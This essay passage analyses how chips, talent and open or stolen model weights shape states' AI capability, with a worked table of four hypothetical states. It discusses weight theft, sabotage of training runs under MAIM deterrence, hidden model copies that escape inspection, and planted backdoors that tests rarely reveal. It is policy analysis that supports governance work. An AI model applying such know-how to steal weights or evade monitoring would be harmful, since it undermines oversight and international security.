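Talent is very hard to measure, even in a single company. In their update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart report that the median number of citations for DeepSeek's researchers rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers had absorbed the company's 2025 work. The measure therefore rose partly because of the success it was supposed to explain. OhmyNews reports that OpenAI's researchers have a median of about 100 citations and an average of 2,481, while DeepSeek's average is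 1,763. DeepSeek's staff look nearly seven times as influential by the median, but OpenAI's look 40 per cent more influential by the average. OpenAI probably employs many engineers who rarely publish, and citations don't show how good they are.

Counts of whole countries have the same weakness. A study by Carnegie China, a research centre, covered 10,280 researchers, about 40 per cent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of them worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 per cent in 2022. China leads by this count, but DeepSeek's founder estimates that it has a twentieth of the United States' compute. Testers find its models a few months behind, which one could not have predicted from either figure alone.

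Researchers can also leave. The Business Times' *归国者* (2026) cites an analysis by The Economist which found that 12 per cent of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, and 28 per cent in 2025. Governments now try to control such moves. When the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, Chinese regulators objected that it had taken 40 key technical staff and related data with it, and reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. A rival's stock of talent can therefore change within a year or two, for reasons unrelated to its schools.

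### The objection from available weights

Measuring a state's AI capability by its chips and the people it has who can train models assumes that it has to build the models it uses. Kimi K3's answers are as good on eight chips as on eight thousand, and the people who run it don't need to be able to train a model. Once a state can run one copy, the quality of its best answer doesn't depend on how many chips or such people it has.

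Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy treats the compute used to train a language model as a proxy for how easily somebody could turn AI into a weapon, and that this misses small systems built for one purpose. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, use models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors with roughly one-fourteenth the power of an H200. *Zhousidun*, a data set of Chinese origin, can be used to train a model to recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

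They argue that if a drone costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a system costing millions, the attacker gains even when its AI is far from the frontier. Such a state needs only models good enough to exploit a particular weakness, and doesn't have to match American models or data centres.

These examples are convincing within their scope, but they raise a separate objection from the one about copied weights. A state that downloads Kimi K3 does not get a working targeting system with it. It still needs engineers and data to train a small model on the right images and put it on a drone. Gupta and Reddie show that chip counts miss some military uses of AI, and that talent partly explains who has them. They do not show that chips stop mattering for work that needs thousands of copies of a large model, and they say they are not claiming compute is irrelevant.

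Some proposals would replace compute thresholds with tests of what a system can do. A hacking test, for instance, would measure how quickly a system running on specified hardware finds flaws in prepared software and how often its attacks work. Such tests come much closer to measuring fielded capability than a chip count does. However, testers need access to the system, so they could assess published models and those that companies submit, but not a model that a foreign intelligence service has stolen and kept secret.

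### Four states with the same weights

A simple calculation separates what weights change from what they leave alone. Suppose every agent a state runs attempts one task. The number of tasks finished is

W = A × p,

where A is the number of agents and p is the chance that the model succeeds. Chips set A, and weights set p.

The table applies this to four imaginary states, using tasks a tenth as long as the frontier model's time horizon. One state trains frontier models. Another has many chips but no leading developer, so its own best model is two years behind. The other two have no large model of their own. One of these has skilled engineers but few chips, and the other has neither skilled engineers nor many chips. The calculation assumes that open weights are four months behind the frontier, that time horizons double every four months, and that the frontier model needs as much hardware as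 Kimi K3. Skilled operators get five agents from each chip, and the state without skilled engineers gets two, roughly what Lambda's basic recipe delivered. The calculation leaves out subscriptions because a foreign government can cut them off.

| State | Chips | Agents | Tasks finished with its own model | With open weights | With stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer of frontier models | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 4,500,000 | 4,500,000 |
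| Many chips, no leading developer | 100,000 | 500,000 | 68,000 | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Skilled engineers, few chips | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,200 | 4,500 |
| Neither | 16 | 32 | 0 | 27 | 29 |

Open weights raise the floor of quality by bringing all three followers to a success rate of 83 per cent on these tasks, against 91 per cent for the producer. But the producer still finishes 11 times as many tasks as the chip-rich state and more than a thousand times as many as the state with engineers and few chips.

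Other people's weights change very little for the producer. It already has a better model, enough chips to run millions of copies, and staff who know how to use them. It can learn from open models, as Thinking Machines did from Kimi K2.5, and it could do a final training run the size of Grok 4's in about six days if it used all its chips. But it loses the exclusive use of its models, either a few months after it releases them or as soon as somebody steals the weights.

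The chip-rich state gains the most in work done. Open weights multiply the number of tasks it finishes by six. Stolen weights add only 9 per cent to that, but they matter more on harder tasks. On a task as long as the frontier model's time horizon, the state's own model would succeed 1.5 per cent of the time, an open model 33 per cent and a stolen frontier model 50 per cent. With any of these models, the state can run only as many copies as its available chips allow. If a foreign cloud company owns the chips, that company's government may also influence how they are used.

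This state is also closest to renewing the model by itself. Its chips could complete a run like Grok 4's in about two months, and it could start from the copied weights instead of random numbers. It lacks a team that has done this before but can try to hire one. The movement of researchers back to China suggests that a good offer and enough chips attract people. Until it succeeds, it depends on further releases or thefts for newer models.

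With open or stolen weights, the state with engineers and few chips goes from having no frontier-class model to running a few thousand agents. Its engineers can integrate the model well, and they can get more from their thousand chips by distilling it into smaller models for simple jobs or by training small systems of the kind that Gupta and Reddie describe. They cannot renew the model by training a successor, however skilled they are. A run like Grok 4's would occupy all their chips for 16 years, and one the size of the largest Chinese runs would take nearly eight months, not counting experiments.

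The state with neither chips nor engineers can finish 27 tasks at a time on two servers. Finished work counts only if somebody uses it, so if the state's offices can use a tenth of the output, only about three of those tasks help anyone. It could pay a foreign company to install and maintain the system, but then it would depend on that company and have nobody to check the model for planted behaviour. It can download the next release as easily as any other state, but would have to pay for the installation again. Libya was in a similar position when it had documents for a bomb that nobody there could build.

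All the numbers in the table would change with different assumptions, and the jump in p depends on how hard the tasks are, but the pattern holds as long as the states use copies of the same weights. Copying can equalise p across the four states but does not change A, and how each state uses the results depends on its people.

### Where the counts go wrong

The objection that states can obtain weights without training a model holds completely for uses that need few copies, such as a single intrusion or the criticism of a war plan. Ranking states by chips is almost useless here once they all have the minimum number needed. Ranking them by researchers counts the wrong people, and the number of experienced hackers, or of officers who can judge the model's advice, would be a better guide.

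The measures fail differently for the chip-rich state. A chip count correctly ranked it second from the start by how much it could do, but didn't show how soon it could do it. Anyone who looked at its researchers, or tested its best model, would have concluded that it needed years to reach frontier capability with those chips. With a stolen model file, it could do so in the time its engineers need to load the model and adapt their serving software, perhaps days or weeks.

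For uses that need many copies, the spread of weights makes chips a better measure of the balance between states than before. If every state has the same weights, any differences in output come from chips and people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly advise great powers to compete in areas such as making AI chips and drones rather than try to be the only state with capable AI. A useful count would include only the chips that a state could devote to running models.

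### A copy that nobody can see

Sastry and colleagues admit that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs. To learn that, outsiders would need the owner to monitor and report the centre's workloads. This matters less for judging whether a state is training a frontier model, because few sites have the chips and power for such a run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily.

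Running a copied model requires no such site. At two kilowatts per chip, the 16 chips of the poorest state in the table draw 32 kilowatts, about one eight-hundredth of the power that the 20,000-chip cluster uses. They would fit in an ordinary ministry's server room and could run Kimi K3 one day and a stolen American model the next. Inspectors can estimate how many bombs a state could build if they know how much plutonium it has, but knowing how many chips it has would let them estimate only how many copies of a model it could run, not how good the model is.

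This makes estimates of a rival's delay unreliable. Suppose analysts think that the chip-rich state needs L months to reach the frontier by its own efforts, and that there is a probability s that it secretly has the weights already. Its expected delay is

(1 − s) × L.

With L = 24 months and a 26 per cent probability of unreported theft (s, from the earlier calculation), the expected delay is about 18 months. But the state is either two years away or already there, so a government that plans for the average will be unprepared if the theft has happened and needlessly alarmed if it hasn't. American analysts made a similar mistake when they left espionage out of their estimates of the Soviet bomb. A better estimate would give both dates and the probability of each.

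Published weights limit how much a stolen model can surprise a state's rivals. Rivals know that the chip-rich state can download Kimi K3, so they should assume that it is at most four to eight months behind the frontier. If it turns out to hold a stolen frontier model, its horizon is two to four times as long as they had assumed. Without open weights, they would have assumed it was two years behind, and its horizon would have been 64 times as long as they expected. Open releases therefore make every state more capable and make it easier for states to judge one another's capabilities.

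That protection is weakest in areas where open models perform worst, such as hacking, so a state with a stolen copy could badly surprise its rivals there. It also fails for models that a developer has never released, because rivals cannot test them and so cannot know how large an advantage a thief would gain from one.

### Theft and sabotage

Hidden copies matter most to governments that think AI could give one state power over all the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state tried to build a system strong enough to dominate its rivals, or took a high risk of losing control of one, rival great powers would sabotage the project. Each side knows this, so none should expect such a project to succeed. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

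"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks possible attacks on a rival's AI projects by how far they escalate a conflict. The lowest step is spying on developers' communications, devices and buildings. Next is covert action, which includes stealing weights and quietly spoiling a training run. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally threats to things that have nothing to do with AI. The paper suggests building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

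Sabotaging a training run leaves both sides without the new model, while stealing the model gives it to both. A state that is confident it can steal its rival's next model has less reason to attack the data centre, since the rival cannot keep a monopoly. The rival also has less reason to hurry, because part of its spending would benefit the thief.

Sabotage becomes much less useful once a model has been copied, because destroying a data centre can delay the next model but does not affect copies stored elsewhere. A government that relies on sabotage therefore has to act before training ends, or at least before anyone copies the result, which leaves it less time to find out whether its suspicions are justified. A chip-rich state may also alarm its neighbours before it has done anything, because stealing a single model would make its chips far more dangerous. They may respond by trying to limit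 its chips, as the American rule of January 2025 tried to do for most countries.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think developers can keep their weights from the strongest states. Closing every route could take years and would mean dismissing many of the researchers American companies depend on, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of them. They recommend security that would stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and regard theft by a rival superpower as probably less dangerous than publication. If somebody publishes a model that could help make biological weapons, terrorists get it too, and nobody can take it back. The three propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

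This advice fits two or three great powers better than other states. Under a ban on open releases, states that rely on them would lose access to some of the strongest models, while states with excellent hackers would keep it. North Korea, which spends heavily on hacking and trains no frontier models, might do better than Brazil. Fewer states would have the models, and it would be harder to tell which ones did, because most copies outside the producing countries would be stolen.

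They also suggest that developers announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do. The fear that a stolen model might act against its user could discourage a ministry from using it for defence, and the thief could not easily check, since tests rarely reveal planted behaviour. But legitimate customers would hear the announcement too, and governments that already worry about what Chinese developers have planted would have a reason to distrust American models equally.

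### Withholding and being seen

A developer that fears theft can keep its best model secret and guard it better. This makes a copy less likely, but it also makes it harder for rivals to judge how far ahead the developer is, and a frightened government may overestimate its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats the theft of weights as a serious risk because it would spread dangerous capabilities and complicate coordination between states. It also asks whether some security measures do harm by restricting what other governments can see.

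MAIM sharpens the conflict because it depends on spying: states can deter a dangerous project only if they can find out about it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that a single unknown flaw in an office chat program or a phone would be enough to spy on most companies. An intruder who can read a developer's messages has a good start on reaching its weights. If the developer closes those gaps, it protects its weights but also stops rivals from monitoring its work.

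Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an AI system that would examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre is creating new destabilising models, so that foreign inspectors learn no secrets. They call the idea speculative. It would also do almost nothing about copied models, because the system would check only for the creation of new ones, and a state with a stolen model would run it somewhere not open to inspection.

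*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises MAIM on other grounds, arguing that such deterrence would probably slow AI progress for a while rather than halt it for good. Better monitoring, aided by AI, may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If developers also learned to resist cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Copied weights strengthen this criticism, since the copies would survive even a successful strike.

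### Agreeing on a slower pace

States could instead agree to train more slowly, in which case the chip count keeps most of its value. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose stopping training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would register chips, license their buyers and build limits into the hardware. The researchers accept that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so they want experts to lower the limit whenever tests show a model reaching the same capability with less compute.

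Hidden copies do not defeat an agreement to limit frontier training, because the agreement depends on knowing who is training a successor, and a state still needs a very large number of chips to do that. A thief with 16 chips could break the rules on theft but not the limit on training. Copies do mean that inspectors have to watch for smaller amounts of compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that if someone could make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it, the threshold for dangerous amounts of compute would be low. Someone who starts from stolen frontier weights would need much less compute than someone who starts from nothing.

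A slower pace would also make theft more attractive. If an agreement stretched the doubling time of horizons from four months to a year, a year-old copy would have half the frontier's horizon instead of an eighth. A stolen model would then stay valuable for years, much as a bomb design does. States that agreed to slow their training would therefore need to protect their existing weights better than they do now.

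The possibility of theft also affects how much a leader loses by slowing down. If a leader is six months ahead and thinks there is a 26 per cent chance that a rival secretly has its weights, its expected lead is only about four and a half months, so it has less to lose. This makes slowing down more attractive only if the leader can check that the rival has stopped training too. Otherwise the same suspicion gives the leader a reason to hurry, because a rival that has the current weights and keeps training could overtake it during the pause.

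The few producers of frontier models could make an agreement on training among themselves, perhaps with the chip-rich states. An agreement on who may possess existing weights would need almost every government to take part, because any of them could hide a copy and inspectors have no reliable way to find one.
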